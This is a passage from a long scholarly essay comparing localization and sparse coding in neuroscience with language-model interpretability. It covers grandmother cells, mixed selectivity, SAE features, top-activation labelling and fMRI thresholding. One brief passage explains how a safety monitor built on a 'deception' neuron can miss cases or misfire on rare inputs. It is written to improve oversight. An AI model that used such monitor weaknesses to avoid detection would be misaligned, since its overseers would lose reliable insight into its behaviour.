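Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman, who had both worked on the 2005 recordings, also disagreed with Bowers. In *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010), they argued that grandmother cells, localist codes and distributed codes lie on a continuum, and that researchers can seldom draw sharp lines between them using real data. They preferred to measure how sparse the activity in each area is, and expected sparseness to differ between early sensory areas and later ones.

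Bowers was right that a few extra responses don't refute a localist code. But his defence makes the theory hard to test with recordings, because a localist can explain almost any extra response as a by-product of similarity. Evidence about how later cells use the response would help more. The term "grandmother cell" has also caused confusion. Barwich points out that researchers have used it both for a cell that responds to one particular grandmother and for one that responds to grandmothers in general, and concludes that neuroscientists mostly forgot the idea without disproving it.

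### Mixed selectivity

Many cells respond to no single thing that a researcher can name, and their activity depends on several things at once. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* defines this mixed selectivity as a neuron's capacity to encode a combination of internal and external variables. If *x* and *y* are two variables in a task, the mixture can be linear or nonlinear:

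$$r_{\text{linear}} = \alpha x + \beta y, \qquad r_{\text{nonlinear}} = xy$$

The effect of a change in *x* on the cell depends on *y* only in the nonlinear case.

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied such cells in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, using recordings of 237 cells in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects one after the other and was then tested on either recognizing or recalling the sequence. The variables were the first object, the second object and the type of test.

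Some cells were selective for one of these variables in the ordinary sense, meaning that their average response differed between, for example, recognition and recall trials. Rigotti and colleagues altered the data to remove such differences from every cell, but a decoder using the whole population could still identify the variable.

For example, suppose a cell fires if the monkey saw object 1 and faces a recognition test, or saw object 2 and faces a recall test. Averaged over the two objects, it fires equally often in both kinds of test, so it doesn't look selective for the test. But if other cells indicate which object the monkey saw, this cell reveals which test it is. A researcher who kept only cells with a clear preference would lose this information.

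Nonlinear mixtures also let a simple readout compute more functions. Let *x* and *y* each be 0 or 1, and suppose a later cell should fire when exactly one of them is 1. No threshold on a weighted sum of *x* and *y* can do this. If a third cell responds to *xy*, the weighted sum *x* + *y* − 2*xy* is 1 when the later cell should fire and 0 otherwise.

Mixed selectivity in single cells doesn't show whether a population has specialized groups. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* treats these two properties separately. If every cell in an area responded to the same mixture of variables, such as 2*x* + *y*, each cell would be mixed but all would belong to one functional type. The representation is "categorical" if the cells fall into distinct types, and non-categorical if the proportions in the mixture vary continuously from cell to cell. The paper found distinct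 types in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in choosing between goods.

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for distinct cell types across the whole cortex in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*. They analysed more than 14,000 units in 43 regions, using data from *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, a project in which 12 laboratories recorded from 139 mice making decisions. Across the whole cortex, cells fell into types that reflected their regions and how those regions connect. Within individual regions, distinct types were rare, and the researchers found them only in primary sensory areas.

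The study also tested every way of dividing the experimental conditions into two groups, to see how many of these divisions a linear classifier could read from a region's activity. The share was close to the maximum in all regions, so activity in an area without specialized cell types can still clearly distinguish the task conditions.

A single task can't rule out specialized cells. If a mouse had a cell for one particular cage-mate, that cell might look silent or irregular in an experiment about visual decisions. But researchers can also overestimate how many cells are specialized. According to Columbia University, Stefano Fusi, one of the paper's senior scientists, said that the field had spent decades "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood". The remaining cells will look more specialized than the full population. Fusi's team is now checking whether its results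 also hold in humans.

### How sparseness depends on the choice of axes

A cell that responds to *x* + *y* counts as mixed only because the researcher described the task in terms of *x* and *y*. If the researcher had chosen *x* + *y* as one of the variables, it would count as perfectly selective. Interpretability researchers make a similar choice when they describe a layer by its neurons or by other directions in its activation space.

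Take a layer with two neurons that represents two features, whether a text is in French and whether it is a legal text. Call the strengths of these features *x* and *y*. The two neurons have the activations

$$n_1 = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}$$

which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees (and flipping one of them).

| Text | French, *x* | Legal, *y* | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
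|---|---|---|---|---|
| French novel | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| English contract | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| French contract | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

For the French novel and the English contract, the activity is sparse on the feature axes and dense on the neuron axes. The reverse is true for the French contract. The distances and angles between the three texts' activity patterns are the same on both sets of axes, and a linear readout with suitable weights works equally well on either. A layer's sparsity is therefore defined only relative to a chosen set of axes.

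Both neurons in this example respond to French and to legal text, so they look polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the two features fit into two dimensions without overlapping. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways neurons can respond to several things without superposition. A neuron's mixed responses are therefore not enough to show that a network has more features than neurons.

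Some axes, which researchers call a privileged basis, have a special status because a network applies a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately. ReLU would leave the English contract's values of 0 and 1 on the feature axes unchanged, but would change the −0.71 on the neuron axes to 0. The result depends on which axes the network uses, so training can tend to line up useful distinctions with the neurons.

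Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, meaning the sets of units that the model needs to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The circuits were about 100 times smaller when the units were neuron activations than when they were components of each layer's output. Each layer computes its output from the activations with a fixed matrix, so the output is only a linear transformation of them, but its axes are not privileged.

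### Neurons or SAE features

Many researchers moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, hoping the features would be the model's real parts. If so, different SAEs should find the same ones. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some of the transferred features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction by adding information it had missed. Others could replace its existing features.

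Leask and colleagues also trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE's latents and found that many of those latents could be split into parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, was roughly a sum of directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. Both descriptions are valid, but they can't both be the list of smallest parts. The researchers suggest choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

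The latents an SAE learns also depend on its random starting point. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared SAEs with 131,072 latents that differed only in their starting points, and found that they shared only about 30 percent of their latents.

The penalty on activity can also distort what a latent seems to stand for. Suppose a model represents both "begins with S" and "snake". On the word "snake", an SAE could activate a latent for each, but it can activate just one by adding the "begins with S" direction to the snake latent and leaving the other latent silent. Researchers call this absorption. The "begins with S" latent then responds to S words in general, with seemingly arbitrary exceptions such as "snake", because these exceptions make the code sparser.

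Even a well-chosen direction can have more than one meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also found pairs of vectors that each worked for one task but together produced an unrelated third task. Researchers therefore can't assume that adding more of a direction will strengthen the same effect. He searched for these vectors on purpose, so they don't show how often the directions that a model uses in ordinary text behave this way.

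If SAE features are not unique, neurons at least have the advantage that everyone finds the same ones. The remaining question is whether explanations in terms of neurons need far more units. Arora and colleagues measured this with a score they call faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is how strongly the model favours the correct verb form over the wrong one. *M* is the whole model, *C* is the model with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average, and ∅ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1.

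About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score. Under an older method of estimating each unit's importance, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than SAE latent circuits, but a better method removed the difference. The main comparison used four simple sentence patterns, and tests on two Gemma models also supported the result. "Sparse" here means that the task depends on few units, not that few are active. A circuit can be small even if each of its neurons does several things in other contexts.

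Cammarata makes the stronger claim that most neurons are also easy to describe. He estimates that 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. When a neuron seems to respond to unrelated things, he attributes this mostly to a process he calls recursive generalization. For example, one neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original sequence. These triggers look arbitrary unless you know how they developed during training.

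He calls the audits preliminary and says that the figure depends on what one counts as a single thing. The cell that responded to both Aniston and Kudrow raises the same difficulty. A neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" has one history but arguably two meanings, and its activity can't determine whether to count histories or meanings.

Shone and Dunlap look at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who compared only the inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic. "John" didn't appear in an automatic description based on when the neuron is active.

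The neuron is interpretable only in a limited sense, because it is simple to describe by its output but doesn't stand for any particular John. In a second paper, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a neuron can be clearly related to a concept and still miss many instances of it.

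A neuron may look selective partly because of the inputs it receives. In mixture-of-experts models, a router decides which subnetworks, or experts, process each token. If an expert receives mostly French, its neurons will look selective for French even if they would respond just as strongly to Spanish. inneratom-ai found that the neurons in experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sends them. In two models, grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tried this on the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where routing depends much less on token identity.

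### Positive and negative activations

Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of a neuron separately because of how neurons work in many current models. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate *g* and a second sum *u*, and multiplies them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u$$

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. When *g* is strongly negative, the activation is close to zero whatever *u* is. When *g* is large and positive, the activation has the same sign as *u*. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector, and a negative one subtracts it.

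A neuron's positive and negative activations can occur on different kinds of text. A neuron that was positive on recipes and negative on sports reports would have two roles, even though each pole had only one. The estimate that 90 percent of poles have one main role therefore doesn't apply to whole neurons. Some neurons use only one sign. The "John" neuron has its effect only through negative activations, so a researcher who looked only at its highest values would miss its role.

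Some neurons in visual cortex have a similar structure. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded neurons in monkeys looking at thousands of photographs, then trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's response. These "digital twins" let them estimate responses to 1.2 million images, far more than a monkey could look at. They kept only the neurons whose responses the networks predicted well enough, 443 in V1 and 205 in V4, a later visual area.

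Many of these neurons fired at a steady rate even when the screen was grey. For each neuron, one kind of feature raised firing above this baseline and another lowered it. The images that produced the weakest responses were about as similar to one another as those that produced the strongest, so they seem to have shared suppressive features rather than merely lacking excitatory ones. The features that excited one neuron often suppressed another.

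Karantzas and colleagues found this two-sided tuning in the less sparse neurons. In V4, they predicted a neuron's activity from how closely an image resembled the images that activated it most and least. The predictions explained 23 percent of the variation for the less sparse neurons and 13 percent for the sparse ones. For the sparse neurons, replacing the least activating images with random ones hardly changed the result, because these neurons have low baselines and little room to fire less.

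In both cases, a description based only on the strongest responses covers half of what the unit does. But suppression works differently in the two. A cortical neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes, so suppression is a fall from its baseline, and its effect on the next cell depends on how that cell responds to fewer spikes. In the artificial neuron, a negative activation has exactly the opposite effect of a positive one. Most of the evidence from cortex also consists of predicted responses, though Karantzas and colleagues checked a small set of images against real recordings. In the less sparse neurons, the image with the lowest predicted response did tend to bring firing below baseline.

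### Judging a unit by its strongest examples

The usual way to label a neuron or an SAE latent is to collect the passages on which it is most active and look for a common theme. This can give the wrong answer even if every passage fits the theme. Suppose that a neuron responds to Colorado 1,000 times in a collection of text, with activations around 8, and to tornadoes 10,000 times, with activations around 5. If both sets of activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the 100 strongest examples will almost certainly all be about Colorado. Yet 91 percent of the neuron's responses are to tornadoes. (Tigges and colleagues describe a real Colorado neuron that also responds to tornadoes, though in that case the tornado responses are the rare ones.)

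The theme shared by a neuron's strongest examples can also come from the data set. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the sentences that most strongly activated the same neurons in several data sets. A neuron often seemed to encode one simple concept in one data set and a different one in another. Each data set covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so its strongest examples may resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with the neuron. Directions that combined several neurons showed the same pattern, so studying directions instead of single neurons doesn't solve the problem.

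Including a neuron's weaker activations usually means giving it a broader label. According to Cammarata, a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic responds more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines and other technology of the period. He thinks these weaker responses are mostly related to the neuron's main theme. Of the neurons he has looked at more closely, about 97 percent are not arbitrary mixtures if he considers only strong activations, so the figure depends on what he counts as strong.

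Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is a good argument for concentrating on strong activations. They also went beyond reading the top examples by tracing which earlier units drive a neuron and which later units use it, and by grouping its activations by function. Most neurons had one function or one that far outweighed the rest, although some were truly polysemantic.

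They then tested their descriptions by using them to predict activity. Given a neuron's description, an AI judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Their method also used the descriptions to help write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Passing these tests is much better evidence for a description than plausibility alone, because a wrong description should fail them.

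A description that lets a judge reach 95 percent accuracy against random text may still be a poor guide to when a neuron fires in ordinary use. Suppose that the neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and that the judge is wrong about 5 percent of those passages and 5 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly identify 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires strongly, but would also pick about 5,000 on which it doesn't. A harder and more useful test would include passages close to the description, such as texts about Utah and Wyoming for a neuron labelled "Colorado".

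The choice of text matters most for safety research. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that an original aim of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has yet seen. A label that is accurate on ordinary web text may be wrong in those situations. If a monitor relies on a "deception" neuron, the important cases are the rare inputs where the neuron fires without deception or doesn't fire when deception occurs. A list of the neuron's strongest examples contains very few of the first kind and none of the second.

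## From a sparse map to a located function

A published map of brain activity usually hides weaker responses, just as a list of a neuron's strongest examples does. The few coloured spots on a grey brain don't establish where the brain performs the task, because other areas may also have responded, and an area may respond without contributing to the task.

### Why parts of a brain map are blank

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity after a delay of a few seconds. A scan can cover more than 200,000 voxels. To make a map, an analyst usually does the following:

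1. Predict how blood oxygen in a voxel would rise and fall if the voxel responded to the task.
2. Fit this prediction to the recording from each voxel, to estimate the size of its response in each person.
3. Divide the average response across people by its uncertainty, to get a score called *t*.
4. Colour the voxels where *t* is above a threshold and leave the rest blank. With so many voxels, the threshold has to be strict to avoid results like the dead salmon's.

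$$t = \frac{\text{mean response}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation across people and *n* is the number of people. A voxel is blank if *t* falls below the threshold. This can happen if the voxel didn't respond, or if its response was small, varied a lot between people, or had a different shape from the prediction.

Suppose voxel A has a response of 4 and voxel B a response of 3, each with an uncertainty of 1, and the threshold is 3.1. The map shows A in colour and B blank. But the difference between them is 1, with an uncertainty of about 1.4 if the errors are independent, so there is no good evidence that A responds more than B. Showing that a function belongs to A and not to B requires testing that difference directly.

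Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, give a real example from an attention task. In one slice of the brain, the standard map showed a single active area, in the right parietal lobe. When they also drew the weaker responses, in fainter colours, a similar area appeared on the left, along with responses in many other places. They showed four very different patterns that all produce the same standard map. In one, both sides respond; in another, the two sides respond in opposite directions; in the third, only the right side responds strongly; and the fourth is probably an artifact. They recommend the fainter colours for all published maps, which would help, though some of the faint areas will be noise.

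### Maps made with much more data

Gonzalez-Castillo, Saad and colleagues (2012) tested what happens to the blank areas with far less noise. They scanned only three people, but each did the same simple visual stimulation and attention task about 500 times. Averaging over *n* repetitions divides random noise by √*n*, so 500 repetitions reduce it about 4.5 times as much as 25 do. Signal changes that followed the timing of the task appeared in over 95 percent of the brain. The researchers concluded that ordinary maps are sparse because of noise and because analysts look for too narrow a range of response shapes.

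Scanning more people can have the same effect as adding more repetitions. According to Discover magazine, Benjamin Thyreau and colleagues analysed scans of 1,326 people and also found that nearly the whole brain responded during simple tasks.

These results are strong evidence that blank areas often respond, but they don't show that 95 percent of the brain helps perform the task. People may become more alert, move their eyes or breathe differently when a task starts, and breathing alone can change blood oxygen. *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* reports significant changes in nearly all regions, including white matter. White matter is mostly fibres that connect regions, so a response in it is unlikely to mean that the brain computes something there.

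Widespread responses are also compatible with specialization. In the same paper, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues found the strongest responses where one would expect them, such as in the occipital lobe for visual tasks. The shape of the response also differed between regions. When they grouped voxels by shape, the groups made anatomical and functional sense, were symmetrical across the two hemispheres, and were similar in all three people. These groups would be hard to explain if every part of the brain did the same thing.

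Widespread activity also appears in recordings of spikes, where blood flow can't explain it. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory published the mouse recordings that Posani and colleagues had analysed, which cover more than 600,000 neurons in 279 brain areas. The mice earned a reward by turning a wheel to move a striped pattern to the centre of a screen. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread. Responses to the pattern were more limited, appearing first in the classical visual areas and then in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also encoded the mouse's choice. How localized the activity looks therefore depends on which variable is measured and when. An area can also be active during a decision because the animal is about to move, whether or not it helps to make the decision.

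### How diffuse effects come to look localized

Many brain-imaging studies measure how brain activity varies with a trait such as anxiety. Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni (2017), in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, simulated two possible patterns in a slice of 4,713 voxels. In the diffuse case, activity in about 72 percent of the voxels was weakly correlated with the trait. In the localized case, 3.8 percent of the voxels had strong correlations and the rest had none. They simulated 10,000 people for each case, drew 2,000 smaller samples, and marked the voxels whose *p*-values were below 0.01.

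With 30 people, a sample correlation must be at least 0.46 to reach that threshold. The strongest true correlation in the diffuse case is 0.14, so a voxel can pass only if chance inflates its correlation to more than three times the true value. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the set-up, using 0.1 and 0.7 as typical true correlations.

| | Diffuse | Localized |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels with a true effect | 72% | 3.8% |
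| Size of the true correlations | 0.05–0.14 | 0.61–0.80 |
| Chance of detecting a typical effect with 30 people | 2% | 97% |
| Voxels marked on average | 2% | 5% |

Both maps are therefore mostly blank, with a few spots where the correlation looks strong. Because neighbouring voxels have similar activity, the marked voxels tend to form clusters, even in the diffuse case. Cremers and colleagues call this tendency of small studies to produce localized maps the "localizationist bias". A stricter threshold makes this bias worse, because only even larger correlations pass.

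A second sample can help tell the two cases apart. In the localized case, most of the same voxels will pass again. In the diffuse case, a voxel with a typical effect has only about a 2 percent chance of passing again, so most spots on the new map will be elsewhere. A larger sample also helps, because the diffuse map keeps spreading as people are added, while the localized one soon stops. But the sample may have to be very large. Even with 150 people, Cremers and colleagues detected fewer than 9 percent of the true effects in the diffuse case.

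They then looked at real scans of 485 people who watched moving shapes that seemed either to interact socially or to move at random. The strongest correlation between a voxel's response and agreeableness, a personality trait, was 0.25. Different samples of 30 people almost never showed the same correlations, much as in the diffuse simulation. The average difference in response to the two kinds of film was much easier to detect, and samples of only 15 people were enough to reliably identify many of the main regions. The problem shown by the simulation is therefore serious for studies of how people differ, but smaller for studies of where people respond to a task on average.

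### What small studies find reliably

In *From maps to models*, Sadil and Lindquist (2026) measured how well small studies recover those average responses. They treated two large data sets, with 384 and 42,578 people, as the truth and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. For each task, they checked whether they could find the ten regions with the largest effects using only the samples.

In the smaller data set, 20 people were nearly always enough to find most of those regions for the emotion, language and motor tasks. The social and working memory tasks needed about 40 to 60 people, and the gambling and relational reasoning tasks 60 to 80. For most tasks, nearly all samples of 20 also had a peak of activity within 10 millimetres of each of the ten highest true peaks. If the cortex has 300 to 400 regions, an average region has a radius of about 8 millimetres, so these peaks were usually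 off by no more than a region or two.

That favors localization, but it concerns only the strongest responses. Sadil and Lindquist measured effects by dividing the average response by its standard deviation across people. In most tasks, fewer than 5 percent of voxels had a large effect (0.8 or more). In the language, motor, social and working memory tasks, about 30 to 40 percent had a small one (0.2 to 0.5). For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect in a single test, a study needs 15 people if the effect is 0.8 and 199 if it is 0.2. A study of 40 people will therefore find most of the strong regions and miss most of the weak ones, even before correcting for multiple tests, which makes the coloured areas of its map much more trustworthy than the blank ones.

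Researchers can detect more weak effects by giving up some precision about where they are. *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference* (Noble, Mejia and colleagues, 2022) examined the correlations in activity between pairs of brain regions, and how these change during a task. With 120 people, methods that test individual connections or clusters of connections still had too little power for more than half of the connections. A single test of the whole brain detected a change every time with only 40 people, but it couldn't identify which connections had changed. A field that tests only individual connections or clusters will find mostly localized effects, even if the real effects are widespread.

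### Specialized regions and their critics

In *The tip of the iceberg*, Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024) argue that brain researchers have relied on such methods for so long that localization seems better supported than it is. They dispute the assumption that each area has one job, citing studies showing that most areas take part in several kinds of mental activity. They also dispute the assumption that each job belongs to one area, pointing out that people can regain language or vision after damage to the tissue that supported it. Finally, they reject the assumption that an area's job stays the same in every context, arguing that it depends on the rest of the network and on the demands of the moment.

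But they don't go as far as Lashley's equipotentiality. They expect quite specialized circuits for sensory and automatic processes, and they accept that studying one area at a time can be useful. They mainly dispute the idea that complex abilities and mental illnesses have simple locations.

The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher has long defended specialized regions. In 1997 she, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun reported that 12 of the 15 people they scanned had an area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that responded more to faces than to common objects. It became known as the fusiform face area. They first located the area in individual people, then tested it with new comparisons, such as faces against houses and faces against hands. Their claim therefore rests on directly comparing conditions in the same voxels, not on the rest of the map being blank. But as with the Jennifer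 Aniston cell, they could compare faces with only a few of the things a person might see.

In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues challenged the idea that the brain represents faces only in the area that responds most strongly to them. They showed six people pictures from eight categories, including faces, houses, cats and chairs. They then split the data in half and compared the patterns of activity across a large part of the visual cortex between the two halves. They could identify the category from the pattern even when they left out the voxels that responded most strongly to that category, so information about faces extends beyond the area with the strongest response.

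Both findings can be true. The face area could be mainly responsible for recognizing faces, while other areas contain information about faces that the brain uses for something else or not at all. Haxby's method can't show whether the brain uses that information to recognize faces, which is one reason researchers have also stimulated face areas electrically.

Language is probably the strongest case for specialization in a complex ability. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), co-authored by Kanwisher, argues that human language processing relies on a dedicated network of brain regions. The evidence includes brain scans and studies of people with brain damage. People with damage confined to the language areas can have severe problems with language while their arithmetic, general reasoning and understanding of other minds remain largely intact.

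A function can have a definite location in each adult brain even though other locations could have supported it. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that some people process language mainly in the right hemisphere, with no apparent disadvantage, and that people who lose a whole hemisphere early in life can develop close to normal abilities.

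### Inferring the function from the place

Researchers often reason in the opposite direction too. They find that an area is active during a new task and conclude that the task involves whatever function they associate with the area. Russell Poldrack analysed this "reverse inference" in 2006. If *A* means that the area is active and *F* that the task involves the function, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(A \mid F)\,P(F) + P(A \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}$$

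Suppose that an area is active in 90 percent of tasks that involve faces and 20 percent of tasks that don't, and that 10 percent of all tasks involve faces. If a researcher finds the area active, the probability that the task involves faces is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.27} \approx 0.33$$

The task probably doesn't involve faces, even though the area nearly always responds to them. Poldrack estimated from a database of published studies that activity in Broca's area would raise the probability that a task involves language from 0.5 to 0.69, which is fairly weak evidence.

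Results from very large data sets make this kind of inference harder. If an area is active in every task with faces but also in 95 percent of the others, finding it active raises the probability that the task involves faces from 10 percent to only about 10.5 percent. The strength of the response may still be informative, but knowing only that the area is active barely helps. The same calculation applies to a monitor that relies on a "deception" neuron.

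### Cut-offs in language models

Researchers can record every activation in a language model exactly, without the measurement noise of a brain scan, but many of their maps are also sparse because of a cut-off. An attribution graph, for example, shows which units contributed to a particular output and how they affected one another. The full graph is usually too large to read, so researchers remove the units and links with the least estimated influence. A small graph may still account for most of the output, but its size depends on how much influence they chose to remove.

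Selecting the top 1 percent of units is an even clearer case, because it returns 1 percent of the units in any model. Suppose that the contributions of 100,000 units to a task follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. The top 1,000 units would contribute, on average, 5.6 times as much as the mean for all units, but only 5.6 percent of the total. A picture of those 1,000 units would look like a specialized network even though the other units supplied more than 94 percent of the contribution.

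AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a selection rule of this kind in *The LLM Language Network*, adapting a standard test that neuroscientists use to find the language areas in a person's brain. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". Their units were the individual numbers in the model's running state after each layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units. They calculated a *t* score for how much larger each unit's activation was on sentences than on non-words, and called the top-scoring units, usually the top 1 percent, the model's language network.

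They then set those units to zero in ten models. Mistral 7B had completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but now it mostly repeated the word "fool". When they removed an equal number of random units, it completed the sentence normally. Removing 0.125 percent of the units, about 164 in the example above, lowered scores on three sets of language tests by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

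Without the comparison with random units, the damage might only show that these models can't cope with losing that many units of any kind. The comparison also shows that the selection method found important units, unlike the activity-based method in Le and Li's experiment.

But a comparison with random units can't establish that the selected units are specifically for language. Some units might matter for everything a model does, and a random sample would contain few of them. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that without its language units a model can't understand its input, so it fails at any task given in words. Damage to the human language network, by contrast, can leave other abilities largely intact. As with the invented French neurons, the experiment is therefore better evidence that the model uses these units than that it has a separate place for language.

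The method was less successful for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units involved in difficult reasoning and in understanding what other people believe, but found them in only some models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) followed this up in 16 models with stricter controls, comparing the top 1 percent of units with random units and with the least active ones. Removing the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop on any of the six tests. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units caused the largest drop.

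They also compared the two kinds of selected units. Removing the units they picked for mathematics hurt performance on the social tests more than removing the units they picked for social reasoning. Comparing each kind only with random units would not have shown this.

Too little data may be part of the reason. The test for social reasoning used only ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs. With so few examples and so many units, many high scores could arise by chance, as they can in a small study of the brain. The language test had 240 examples of each kind and a much more obvious contrast between them.

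The choice of contrast also affects which units a researcher finds. Sentences differ from made-up words in grammar, meaning, familiarity and much else. Han and colleagues used pairs of inputs that differed much less, such as "the key" and "the keys", which require "is" and "are". They picked the top 0.1 percent of neurons by estimated effect on the answer instead of by activity. Removing the neurons that mattered for one language task reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 percentage points on average, but by less than half a point on reasoning tasks. They found the same general pattern with several other cut-offs.

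A researcher may also find the same units every time without finding where the model performs the computation. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for the 1 percent of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, separately for 67 points of English grammar. For each point, they selected units twice, using different halves of the sentences, and the two selections shared between 63 and 95 percent of their units. When they used only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, the overlap was about 1 percent. So the method was probably not just picking the same few unusually active units whatever the contrast.

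On average, removing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. But the drop was 20.9 points in a Gemma model and only 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how consistently they could locate the units for a point of grammar and how much removing those units lowered accuracy.

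## From units that are active together to modules

Kryvosheieva and colleagues kept finding the same grammar units even in a model that barely relied on them. Similarly, researchers often group units that are active together, and these groups look like modules with separate functions but may not be. Testing this requires changing one group and measuring how that affects what the others do.

### What counts as a module

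The economist Herbert Simon described one kind of part in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). In his terms, a system is nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. For two parts, A and B, the interaction strengths look like this, where ε is a small number:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} W_{AA} & \varepsilon W_{AB} \\ \varepsilon W_{BA} & W_{BB} \end{pmatrix}$$

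Over a short period, each part behaves almost as if the other were absent. Over a longer period, one part still depends on the other, but mainly on its overall level rather than its details. Simon's example was a building in which heat moves easily within a room but slowly through the walls.

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, counts two parts of a process, A and B, as modules if they are separately modifiable. To show this, an experimenter finds one factor, F, that changes A but not B, and another, G, that changes B but not A. In a reaction-time task, F might be how blurred a digit is, and G might be how awkward the required response is.

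These ideas can come apart, because a weak connection may carry a signal that the receiving part can't do without. "Module" here has Sternberg's sense, with some tolerance. If Δ(*a*) is the damage to function *a* when someone changes part A, then A is a module for *a* if Δ(*a*) is clearly larger than the damage from an equally large random change, and

$$\Delta(b) \le \tau\,\Delta(a) \quad \text{for every other function } b \text{ tested}$$

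where τ is a limit such as one third. Whether something is a module therefore depends on the functions tested, the kind of change and the limit. Several other groupings are easy to mistake for modules.

| Grouping | What its units have in common | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation cluster | They respond to the same inputs | Recordings |
| Structural module | They connect mostly to one another | A map of the connections |
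| Brain region | They are close together | Anatomy |
| Functional module | Changing them affects one function and little else | Interventions |

Even with interventions, the number of modules can be hard to infer. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on a later paper by Sternberg, points out that he reasons from modules to the data they would produce, while experimenters usually want to infer modules from data. Suppose a task succeeds only if two independent parts both succeed, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Impairing the first part to 0.6 lowers accuracy from 0.72 to 0.48. If the second part's probability is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same impairment lowers accuracy from 0.36 to 0.24, which is half as large a drop. The parts therefore seem to interact, even though they are separate. The two drops are equal on a logarithmic scale.

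### Two ways shared activity can mislead

When some units are active together and the others are at exactly zero, removing the others changes nothing. This partly supports the inference that the active group works alone and is therefore a module. But it gives no information about the units that receive the group's signals.

Suppose a model reads weather reports and classifies each day as hot or not. Each report gives the temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, never both. Group A passes on Celsius temperatures, group B converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, and a shared unit D adds their outputs and classifies the day as hot if the total is above 30.

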